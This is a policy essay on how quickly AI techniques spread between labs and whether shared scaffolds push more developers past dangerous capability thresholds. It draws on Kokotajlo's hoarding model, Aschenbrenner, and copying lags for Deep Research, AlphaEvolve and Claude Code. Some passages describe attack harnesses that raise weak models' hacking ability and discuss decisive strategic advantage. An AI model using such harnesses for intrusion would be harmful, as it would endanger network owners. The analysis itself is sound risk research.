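The reply depends on evidence that scaffolds greatly improve weaker models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent experiment, in which strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers and could write any software around the weaker model, whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers tested the scaffolds on 3,900 questions about what people in short stories know, believe and want. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91, and the score improved in every setup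 they tried. A stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash, gained less.

In this arrangement, a strong model does the difficult work once, and anyone who has the harness can then run it with the cheap model. But most of the improvement came from moving reasoning from the model into ordinary code, sorting questions by type, and forcing answers into the right format. On one of the four tests, the harness writers found rules that were enough to work out the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a harness can make up for a model's weaknesses on a family of similar problems, but not that the weak model became more capable in general or that the method would work on a task as varied as breaking into an unfamiliar network.

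There is some evidence about network attacks too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by a consulting firm that sells cyber-defence services, argues for assessing the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. According to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article about the report, the firm tested 18 American and Chinese models on their ability to find flaws and carry out attacks. Claude Mythos scored 80 points and Claude Sonnet only 13, yet Sonnet performed comparably to Mythos when the testers ran it in an attack harness. The harness helped by keeping the model on task, recovering from failures and linking single actions into longer attacks.

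If that result is typical, the objection is mostly wrong about hacking. But the result comes from one company's index, and the company sells to worried customers. AISI's results partly agree with it. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A harness could supply the planning ability but probably not the hacking skill. AISI also thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

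The objection is still right that some models are too weak for any scaffold to make them dangerous. Better models may also benefit more from elaborate scaffolds, as Goemans and colleagues point out, so a new technique could improve weaker models and still widen the lead of the best ones. Safety depends on how many models are close enough to a dangerous level of capability for the next technique to take them past it.

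### Four developers and one threshold

A shared technique can raise every developer's capability without warning and without changing their order. Suppose that four developers have models with effective training compute of 100, 60, 30 and 10, in arbitrary units, and that a model becomes dangerous at 200, so none is dangerous yet. If someone then publishes a technique that doubles every model's effective compute, the leading model becomes dangerous and the order stays the same.

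| Developer | Before | After a gain of 5 | After a gain of 20 | Gain needed to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 300 | 1,200 | 3.3 |
| C | 30 | 150 | 600 | 6.7 |
| D | 10 | 50 | 200 | 20 |

A gain of 5 takes A and B past the threshold. A gain of 20 also takes C past it and brings D exactly to it. The ratios between them stay the same, so A has ten times as much effective compute as D in every column. To reach the threshold without the technique, C would have had to train a model with 6.7 times as much compute, and D one with 20 times as much. That would have cost them a lot of money and given everyone else some time to react.

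Gains of 5 and 20 are plausible. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed, including some that require fine-tuning, gave gains above 5, and some gave more than 20. But their second estimate for step-by-step prompting was only 1.2 to 2. A gain of 1.2 wouldn't bring anyone to the threshold, and a gain of 2 would just bring A to it. So the pessimist also has to show that some models are already close to a dangerous level, or that the gains from several techniques will accumulate.

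The example assumes that the technique helps all four models equally. If it helps large models more, D may never reach 200, and A's lead grows. If it helps small models more, as Qian and colleagues' harnesses did, the gaps between the models shrink and D reaches 200 sooner.

The argument also depends on a single, fixed threshold. Different harms need different levels of ability, and those levels depend on how good the defences are. Suppose A uses its model to protect everyone, and an attacker needs at least half of A's effective compute to succeed. B, with 60% of A's compute, can succeed both before and after the technique appears, while C and D can't succeed in either case. The shared gain makes no difference here because the danger depends on the attacker's compute relative to A's.

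Which of these is closer to the truth probably varies by field. In cybersecurity, defenders can use better models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October 2026, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the strain on emergency response teams looked like the system working, since more people were now repairing the internet. Biology may be closer to the fixed threshold. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A laboratory with a far better model could therefore still be unable to protect people from the agent.

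If models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, a shared technique can give no developer a decisive advantage and still raise the number of developers with a dangerous model from none to four.

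## The case that one lab can still build a lead

A third group accepts that most techniques spread but thinks one laboratory could still pull ahead. The laboratory would need discoveries it doesn't share, though it may need far fewer of them than are already public.

### Leading with a fifth of the discoveries

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project can lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them private. It can use all published discoveries plus its own private ones. Since every project has the same public discoveries, the one with the most private discoveries is ahead of every other project.

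Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the model. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 10 innovations a year, lab A hoards 3 and lab B hoards 2. Each lab can use the published innovations plus its own, so A gains 13 a year and B gains 12. After four years A has 52 and B has 48, although A produced only a fifth of the innovations made in that time.

Now suppose every secret leaks after one year. After four years, both labs have the 40 public innovations and the 15 secrets from the first three years. A also has 3 secrets from the fourth year and B has 2, so A has 58 innovations in total and B has 57.

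| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, no leaks | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 10 years, no leaks | 130 | 120 | 10 |
| 4 years, secrets leak after one year | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| 10 years, secrets leak after one year | 148 | 147 | 1 |

In general, if A hoards h_A innovations a year, B hoards h_B, and a secret lasts L years, then

gap after t years = (h_A − h_B) × the smaller of t and L.

In this formula, the amount of public research doesn't affect the gap. The gap depends on how much more the leader hides than its nearest rival does, and on how long the leader's secrets last. Leaks also leave A with more innovations than it would have had otherwise (58 instead of 52), because it gets B's secrets too. A laboratory that cared only about making progress, and not about staying ahead, would therefore be better off if everything leaked.

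Without leaks, the gap grows every year, but the ratio between the laboratories stays at 13 to 12. B gains 12 innovations a year, so a gap of 4 puts it four months behind. Kokotajlo's larger claim depends on AI innovations speeding up further research, which he left out of the basic model. Suppose each innovation makes a laboratory's own research 1% faster. With 52 innovations, A would hoard about 4.6 a year, and with 48, B would hoard about 3, so the gap would grow by 1.6 a year instead of 1. Public research would also speed up, which shortens the leader's lead, measured in years, as Kokotajlo conceded in his 2021 review.

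### How long a secret lasts

Kokotajlo argues that if AI makes research 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and successful spying won't speed up nearly as much, because people will still work in companies and governments much like today's and use more or less the same internet. More secrets would therefore pile up before any got out. In the example with leaks, a tenfold speed-up would raise the gap from 1 innovation to 10. B would also learn ten times faster, so it would still be about 24 days behind, but each day would contain ten times as much progress.

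Even a successful theft may not help the thief immediately. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, but Kokotajlo notes that it still took four more years to build its own. The comparison suits training methods better than prompts, because a laboratory that steals a training method still needs chips and data, just as a country with a stolen bomb design still needed material and factories. A stolen prompt can be used the same day. Kokotajlo isn't confident about any of this, since new technology might make spying easier or harder.

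A lab that keeps its discoveries secret still needs money. Kokotajlo points out that AI companies regularly go years without a profit, and that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thinks a leader could live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years. That would be harder in a very fast-growing economy, where a rival that sold its technology could reinvest the income and soon have far more to spend. But a company that sells only its model's answers faces a weaker tradeoff between income and secrecy than a maker of steam engines did.

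### What a few months could be worth

Kokotajlo estimates that a thirty-year lead would have been enough for a decisive advantage during the Industrial Revolution, so a three-year lead would be enough if progress were ten times faster. He bases this on military history. The world's best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships arrived, and later ships made those obsolete in turn. He also compares military strength using Elo ratings, the chess scores in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He is fairly confident that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the whole world of thirty years earlier.

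In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and start hoarding. The first is a year ahead of the second, but spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months. He writes that, with everything moving so fast, six months would be like 15 to 150 years, but multiplying half a year by his speed-up of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. To equal 30 years, a six-month lead would need a speed-up of at least 60, so the scenario works only towards the fast end of his range. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, assuming that AI does bring such a speed-up.

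A company may also need a lead of more than thirty years to gain a decisive advantage. That figure comes from great powers, which already had large armies and a sizeable share of the world's industry. A company with better software would have to turn that software into weapons, money or political control, and governments could tax, regulate or seize the company while it tried. Better equipment does not always bring the result its owner wants, either. The United States had far more modern weapons than the Taliban in Afghanistan and still lost the political struggle there.

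### Whether rivals could combine

A coalition could overtake the leader in Kokotajlo's model. If the model included a laboratory C that hoarded 2 innovations a year, as B does, then after four years without leaks B and C together would have 56 innovations (the 40 public ones and 16 secrets), against A's 52.

This works only if B and C can share their secrets without A getting them. If they publish everything, they still have 56, but A now has 68. The coalition therefore has to be as secretive as the leader, even though more people know its secrets and it has more than one company to guard. It can also try to cut A off from public research, but that would take something like a worldwide embargo.

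Kokotajlo doubts that AI companies could combine easily, because their research depends on a few unusually talented people talking face to face. That reason may weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because the work will depend less on those conversations and more on computing power, which companies can pool by contract.

He also argues that a coalition that succeeds is in effect another project, so a single project could still gain a decisive advantage. This gives little support to the claim that the leading laboratory can win, but it suggests that a successful coalition might be nearly as worrying as a successful company, since only a few people would control it.

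### Training a public technique into a model

A laboratory can also make a private gain from a technique that everyone knows by building it into a model. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes an AI model from a "compound AI system", which combines at least one model with parts that the model didn't learn in training, such as search tools, repeated calls or a prompt template. Prompts and scaffolds are both parts of such systems. A "system-to-model innovation" occurs when a developer takes a lesson from one of these systems and builds it into the training or design of a model, which can then do the task without the extra parts.

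Their main example is chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step. At first this depended on the prompt. OpenAI then trained o1 to do it without special prompting, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to favour outputs that earn a reward. The benefit of such reasoning was already widely known, but OpenAI's method of training a model to do it well was private, and users of o1 couldn't see the full reasoning.

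In the earlier formula for one laboratory's advantage over another, this moves a gain from g (shared with rivals) to s (not shared). Suppose a public prompt multiplies the effective training compute of both laboratories' models by 3, and A then finds a private training method that raises its own gain from 3 to 9. A now has a new threefold lead, even though B can still use the prompt.

Absorbing a system into a model can also make it much cheaper to run. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did both with a single network. Schiestle and Imbrie report that it beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 and used 4 of Google's specialised AI chips where AlphaGo had used 48. The single network was only one of several changes, so it doesn't account for all of the improvement.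 But a laboratory that similarly absorbed an expensive scaffold into its model could stop paying to run the scaffold while its rivals still had to.

Schiestle and Imbrie see this mainly as good news for people outside the big laboratories, who can now contribute to frontier advances. They want governments to give outside researchers more access to models and inference compute, partly because the large prompting community keeps finding new techniques. In Kokotajlo's model, though, those techniques become public, and the laboratories with the most chips and the best private methods are best placed to train them into a new model. Widening access in order to spread innovation could therefore help the leading laboratories most.

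The case of o1 also shows how hard it is to keep the unpublished part of a method private. OpenAI had gained an advantage from a public technique, but at least two competitors had similar models within months. In November 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced R1, a reasoning model that beat o1 on two mathematical tests. A week later Alibaba released a reasoning model that anyone could download. Schiestle and Imbrie take DeepSeek's result as a sign that a laboratory can make such gains without the resources of the top American companies.

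### Public techniques and private chips

Inference compute can give one laboratory an advantage even when no laboratory has any secrets, but not if it needs only a few answers. Schiestle and Imbrie cite OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who suggested that spending $0.15 on a query instead of $0.01 could improve performance as much as spending $10 billion on training instead of $1 billion. On those figures, the extra inference would cost as much as the extra training only after about 64 billion queries, so a small laboratory can get a few excellent answers without paying for a huge training run.

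Suppose laboratories A and B both want AI systems to do the same thousand research tasks, and A has ten times as much inference compute. If models stop improving after a short period of thought, A's extra compute can't improve its result on any one task. Then someone publishes a scaffold that lets models make good use of far more compute. A can now use ten times as much compute per task as B. Although the scaffold is public and works on both laboratories' models, it gives A a new advantage on those tasks. By Ord's rule of thumb, that advantage is equivalent to having 10^0.7, or about 5, times as much training compute.

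The real differences in compute may be much larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their own systems with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) Wildeford was speaking loosely, and a company presumably spends most of that compute on doing more tasks at once, not on thinking longer about each. In any case, a decisive advantage would have to be over other leading laboratories, which also have huge numbers of chips.

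### Aschenbrenner on stolen algorithms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that secrets could decide the race. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, he estimated that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress. He expected Western laboratories to have much better algorithms than their rivals by default. He wrote that within a few years, this advantage might help them as much as a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times bigger.

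But he thought they were about to lose it, because security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily steal the crucial algorithms, or even the weights of a finished model. China could then compete by building more than the United States. It could already make adequate chips, in his view, and in the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

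The same formula shows why he cared so much about theft. Suppose a Chinese lab has twice as much training compute as an American one, but the American lab's secret methods multiply its effective compute by 10. The American lab then has five times as much effective compute as the Chinese lab. If China steals the methods, the American lab loses that advantage and has only half as much effective compute as its rival.

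Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be as decisive militarily as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, he wrote, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expected billions of automated scientists to get through decades of military research in those one to three years. If AI improved itself quickly enough, he thought, even a lead of a few months might be decisive. The leader might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

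That is a much bigger claim than the one about algorithms, and he gives less support for it. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how many practical obstacles could slow progress. After designing a new weapon, someone would also have to build thousands of them, and a nuclear-armed country that saw this happening would have time to react. He says robot factories would speed up production, but those would have to exist first.

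Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. A laboratory two years ahead could stop for six months during the most dangerous period to check that its systems were under control, but one only two months ahead probably wouldn't risk it. On this view, the spread of techniques is harmful even if it keeps any one country from dominating, because it reduces the time that the leader might have spent on precautions.

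In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that the best Chinese models were at most comparable to those of second-tier American labs. DeepSeek's R1 appeared later that year, and by 2026 the best open-weight models, including Chinese ones, were only months behind closed models in AISI's hacking tests. If American algorithms are worth a cluster 10 or 100 times bigger, the advantage is hard to see in those results. China may have stolen the methods, as he feared, or its researchers may have found their own or learned enough from what others had published, but the length of the gap doesn't show which.

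### What Anthropic kept from the public

There is better evidence that leading laboratories now have methods they want to hide. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The use of AI in research probably caused more than half of the acceleration.

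Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the same grounds in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter written for Anthropic. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning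 added to his concern that AI companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

This is the sort of hoarding that Kokotajlo described, and a company that thought its rivals already knew everything useful would have less reason to do it. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons for confidentiality, and outsiders can't check how valuable the hidden material is. Much of it may be measurements and forecasts rather than methods, though these could still show a competitor which lines of research are productive. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it.

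Kokotajlo's basic model leaves out the feedback in which a laboratory's discoveries speed up its later research. METR's central finding, a doubling of speed, bears on that feedback. A laboratory moving twice as fast would gain a year's worth of old-rate progress every year on a rival still improving at the old rate. At the low end of METR's range it would gain less than four months, and at the high end two years. But METR compared Anthropic's pace only with Anthropic's own earlier pace. If its competitors are speeding up just as much, Anthropic gains nothing on them.

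Rivals may find it hard to tell that a lab is pulling ahead. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A coalition against a frontrunner would need to notice the lead in time, but its members would be judging the frontrunner mostly by the models it had chosen to release.

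## How quickly rivals copy a new technique

In Kokotajlo's model, the gap between the leader and its nearest rival stops growing once the leader's secrets begin to leak, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how long secrets last. The closest measure of this is the copying lag, the time between the first demonstration of a technique and its working use by others. The best-documented lags since 2025 range from a few hours to about a month. Chain of thought, an older and more famous technique, took about a year and a half to become established.

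A copy can work and still be much worse than the original. One way to express its quality is the share of the gain that it recovers:

recovered share = (copy's score − baseline) / (original's score − baseline)

The baseline is the score people could get before the technique appeared. A copy recovers none of the technique's gain if it only matches the baseline, and all of it if it matches the original technique's score.

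### Chain of thought, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. Christiano, who worked there at the time, wrote in 2023 that several people outside the company independently came up with chain of thought within two months of the release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed the idea before training GPT-3. He didn't name any of the discoverers. Frequent rediscovery would also support his argument that publishing information about AI agents does little to speed up progress.

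The idea was in print by February 2021, when Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a paper on prompting that included the phrase "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." Kojima and colleagues later tested this phrase on MultiArith. Accuracy was 72.2% with it, 78.7% with "Let's think step by step" and 17.7% with no phrase, so the earlier phrase produced about 89% of the later one's gain. Anyone who read the 2021 paper had nearly the whole technique fifteen months before Kojima and colleagues measured its effect. However, they used a newer model, and the phrase may have helped the GPT-3 of 2021 much less.

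Chain-of-thought prompting became well known through two papers in 2022. In January, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve more problems when the prompt contains worked examples with the reasoning written out. In May, Kojima and colleagues showed that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" also helped, without any examples.

Christiano says the start was slow because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. Both reasons are plausible, since OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021 and the technique does little for weaker models. The lack of measurements probably mattered too. A user who gets a better answer after rewording a question may put it down to luck, but a table of scores gives other laboratories a reason to try the method.

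The lag for chain of thought is a few weeks if measured until a second person has the idea, or about eighteen months if measured until other people can rely on it. The longer figure matters more for the balance between laboratories, because a technique doesn't change what they can do until they trust it.

Popularity isn't a good sign that a technique works. Christiano says that AutoGPT, an early agent that prompted a model in a loop, and LangChain, a toolkit for building such agents, both became popular before they were useful in practice.

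### Deep Research

At the start of February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports on what it finds. OpenAI disclosed little about the software that guided the model. The next day, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), which describes how its engineers gave themselves 24 hours to rebuild that software and release the code.

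The engineers took a text-based web browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, a Microsoft research agent, and changed them very little. Their main choice was to let the model write its actions as short programs, which can run several searches at once and store the results for later steps. The agent scored 55.15% on GAIA, a set of questions that require several rounds of searching and reasoning. OpenAI's agent had scored 67.36%. When the engineers made their model write its actions in JSON, a standard data format, its score fell to 33%.

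The share of OpenAI's gain that the copy recovered depends on the baseline. GPT-4 without any agent software scored just under 7%, and the copy recovered about 80% of the gain over that score. But Magentic-One, which was already available, scored about 46%, and the copy recovered about 43% of the gain over that. The second figure is a fairer estimate of what a day's work achieved.

Hugging Face expected to need a better browser to fully match OpenAI's agent, because its own could handle only text. It also copied only the scaffold, not the training. OpenAI's agent ran on a version of its unreleased o3 model optimised for browsing and data analysis, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica*. (The article also says that the copy matched OpenAI's score, but the scores were twelve points apart.) Hugging Face's public demo was also fragile.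 One user reported that it had tried to send the model 419,624 tokens, or word pieces, when the limit was 128,000.

OpenAI wasn't the first to build such an agent. *Agents Go Deep*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Google launched a product with the same name in December 2024 and that the open-source project gpt-researcher was automating web research in 2023. The general idea was already public, but OpenAI had made it work much better, and Hugging Face copied only part of that improvement in a day.

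### Manus

The next widely copied agent was Manus, which the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched in early March 2025 by invitation only. China Daily reported that people were reselling invitation codes for nearly 100,000 yuan, or about $13,800. Developers from MetaGPT, an open-source agent project, soon released a free alternative. Liang, Xiang and colleagues say in *OpenManus* that they launched the prototype within three hours.

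They also call it "a simple implementation" and give no test scores. It came with settings for GPT-4o, so users had to pay for a commercial model. The project shows that experienced developers can rebuild the basic structure of a new agent in an afternoon. It is unknown whether the prototype could do the work that made people pay for Manus invitations.

Manus competed with OpenAI's Deep Research. ETCentric's *Startup Claims AI Agent Manus Is an Autonomy Breakthrough* (2025) reports Butterfly Effect's claim that Manus beat OpenAI's agent on the GAIA benchmark. If so, a start-up had a higher-scoring agent about a month after OpenAI released its own. That month doesn't show how long copying took, though, because the work on Manus may well have begun before Deep Research came out. China Daily reported at the launch of Manus that the team had been quietly building its agent.

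### AlphaEvolve

On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a scaffold for discovering algorithms. Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. Google DeepMind described this design but kept the code private.

Six days later, *OpenEvolve* (2025) presented an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Its developer tested it on a problem from the AlphaEvolve paper, fitting 26 circles of any size into a 1-by-1 square to maximize the sum of their radii. The sum rose from 1.87 with the starting program to 2.18 in the tenth generation, 2.32 in the hundredth and 2.634 with the final program. AlphaEvolve reached 2.635, so the copy recovered 99.9% of the improvement over the starting program.

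When progress stalled, the developer helped by changing the search settings and rewriting the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. The final program used a standard optimisation routine. The developer also knew from Google's paper that a sum of 2.635 was possible, and so could tell that 2.32 could be improved.

Later copies needed fewer trials or cheaper models. In September 2025, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reported beating AlphaEvolve's packing after testing fewer than 150 programs, when comparable systems typically needed thousands. In October, *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With a small open-weight model, it beat AlphaEvolve on both problems about packing circles in a square, at about a tenth of the cost of using leading closed models. It did substantially worse on a group of problems called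 autocorrelation inequalities. Roughly matching AlphaEvolve on a range of problems thus took about five months, compared with six days on one problem.

These scaffolds may also be easy to copy because they aren't the hardest part. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that much simpler methods do about as well as such systems, some of which run to thousands of lines of code. It also mentions a study that used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, where a good formulation of the problem or a hint about a relevant theorem could decide whether the system found a better result or got stuck. A rival who downloads the scaffold therefore still needs someone who knows how to set up the problem.

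AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google had been using this method for over a year when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, so it had some version of the system by the spring of 2024. Outsiders copied the system within six days of hearing about it, but Google had already kept it to itself for more than a year.

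Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%, a very small example of the "recursivity" that Yudkowsky worried about. Google's head start wasn't completely hidden, because in 2023 the company had published an earlier system, which worked on single functions, and anyone could have started from that.

### Claude Code

Rivals have been imitating Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, since early 2025. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) examined 246 public code repositories and recorded when each began. Claude Code's repository dates from 22 February 2025. The repository for OpenCode, an open-source alternative, began 27 days after Claude Code's, and the one for OpenAI's Codex began 53 days after Claude Code's.

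Those dates suggest that Anthropic had competitors with the same kind of product within one or two months. But they show when each public repository began, which isn't necessarily when the program first worked well. The later programs also weren't simply copies, since OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, had existed since March 2024.

Products of the same kind can differ in quality. Zaninotto cites a test of one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks. The model solved 68% of the tasks in the worst harness and 88% in the best. The gap is only five tasks, and some of it could be luck, but a rival with a similar design could well be clearly behind.

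On 31 March 2026, rivals got to see the full source code of Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic had accidentally included a debugging file that pointed to the code in a routine update. Within hours, people had copied the code to other sites and were analyzing it. The code-sharing site GitHub already had more than 40,000 copies when Anthropic took the code down, according to *Inside Claude Code*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

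A developer named Sigrid Jin then used AI tools to rewrite the harness in Python, in a project called *Claw Code*. One summary says the first version appeared within hours of the leak, but the project's own description said the Python version was "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement". The project got 50,000 stars on GitHub in two hours, which is a measure of attention rather than quality.

The leak probably changed less than those numbers suggest. Axios notes that outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code and that Anthropic then sent a takedown notice. Most of the new information was about features that Anthropic had apparently finished but not released. Competitors hadn't copied these features because they hadn't seen them. One let Claude review its last session for lessons to use in later conversations, and another kept it working in the background while the user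 was away.

### The lags side by side

| Technique | First demonstration | First working copy | Lag | How good the copy was | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | mid-2020, GPT-3 users | other GPT-3 users, within two months of its release | weeks; about 18 months to a measured method | unknown at first | reliable gains, wide access to the model |
| Deep Research | early February 2025, OpenAI | 4 February 2025, Hugging Face | about 1 day | 55.15% against 67.36% on GAIA | specially trained model, visual browser |
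| Manus | early March 2025, Butterfly Effect | March 2025, MetaGPT members | 3 hours to a prototype | no scores | any evidence of equal quality |
| AlphaEvolve | 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind | 20 May 2025, OpenEvolve | 6 days | 2.634 against 2.635 on one problem | human help partway; breadth |
| Claude Code as a product | 22 February 2025, Anthropic | 21 March 2025, OpenCode | 27 days | no common test | similar product, not a copy |
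| Claude Code after the leak | 31 March 2026, source exposed | within hours, Claw Code | hours | partial rewrite | some of the original's functions |

OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, was one of the most popular agents of 2026, but it is not in the table. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of AI agents, attributes its "viral adoption" to how simple and accessible it was. By April there were enough variants for *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) to compare. But anyone could download OpenClaw's code, so its popularity shows how fast a free product can spread and doesn't tell us how long rivals need to reproduce something they can't see.

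### Copying, rediscovery and publication

Rivals can also arrive at the same design without copying. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that at least eight, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, let one agent hand out work to others. The study calls this "strong evidence of convergent evolution", meaning that separate teams reached the same solution because it suits the problem.

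This supports the premise that techniques are easy to find, but less strongly than the study suggests. Dividing work between a manager and assistants is an obvious idea, and the study counts any version of it. The teams could also read one another's code. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which compares five coding agents, notes that the developers of Qwen Code built it from a copy of Google's Gemini CLI. They then improved it, and its system for letting users run their own code at set points in the agent's work became the most comprehensive of the five.

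Whether a rival copies a design or rediscovers it makes little difference to the balance between laboratories. The distinction matters for secrecy, because hiding code can delay copying but can't stop others from having the same idea.

Laboratories also publish their designs. In March 2026 Anthropic described in detail a scaffold that builds whole applications over several hours. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the result as a user would and reports faults. The account explains how the engineer wrote the grading criteria and how many rounds of tuning the evaluator needed before it stopped accepting mistakes. In April Anthropic published a more general guide, *Agent Harness Design* (2026). Outsiders have published designs too, including a 2025 pipeline for Mathematical Olympiad problems and a scaffold by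 the company Poetiq.

A company that sells access to a model has an obvious reason to share its scaffolds, because customers with better scaffolds get more out of the model. It also loses little by sharing them, because scaffolds go out of date quickly. For example, the Anthropic engineer's earlier harness regularly restarted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an empty memory, because the model tended to rush its work as its memory filled up. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineer dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, splitting the work into short stages became unnecessary too.

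A one-month copying lag matters more when new models quickly make a technique obsolete. A rival that takes a month to copy a scaffold misses a sixth of its useful life if a better model replaces it after six months, and half if that happens after two. But an advantage that disappears with the next model is hard to turn into a lasting one.

### Whole models take longer

Rivals need months to match a whole model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is larger in hacking, where Epoch AI (2026) estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7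 months behind on cyber*. That is at the upper end of the four to seven months that AISI found in July.

These figures measure something slightly different from the lags in the table. For a given score s, the gap is

gap(s) = date an open model reached s − date a closed model first reached s.

The three-month gap can close without any copying, since the developer of the open model may reach the same score in its own way. The gap is also measured between released models. Leading laboratories have stronger models in-house, so outsiders are more than three months behind what those laboratories can do.

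A scaffold takes hours or weeks to copy because it is only software, and the copier can rent a model to run it on. Matching a model is much harder because a developer has to train one, which takes chips, data and money. Techniques that a laboratory trains into a model seem to fall in between. DeepSeek, for example, announced its rival to OpenAI's o1 about two months after o1 was released.

How far a follower lags depends on whether it can use the leader's model. A company that can rent the model is behind only by the time it takes to copy the scaffold. A government or criminal group that the leader won't serve has to use open weights, so it is behind by at least the gap between the models, however quickly it copies the prompts. Hugging Face's agent fell between these cases because it could call commercial models but not the version of o3 that OpenAI had tuned for the task. This may explain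 much of the twelve-point gap.

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain who writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that military planners should assume AI ideas spread in weeks or months. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons. The physics has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because the materials are scarce and governments can control them. He thinks the materials for AI are much harder to restrict, so the advantage will go to whoever has the computing power, skilled people and organisation to use new ideas first.

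The lags for scaffolds support his claim about how quickly ideas spread. But he treats leaked weights, published research and new models as one trend, though they spread at different speeds. LLaMA spread within weeks because someone leaked the finished weights. Without a leak, even the best-funded open developers are still months behind.

### The techniques that stayed secret

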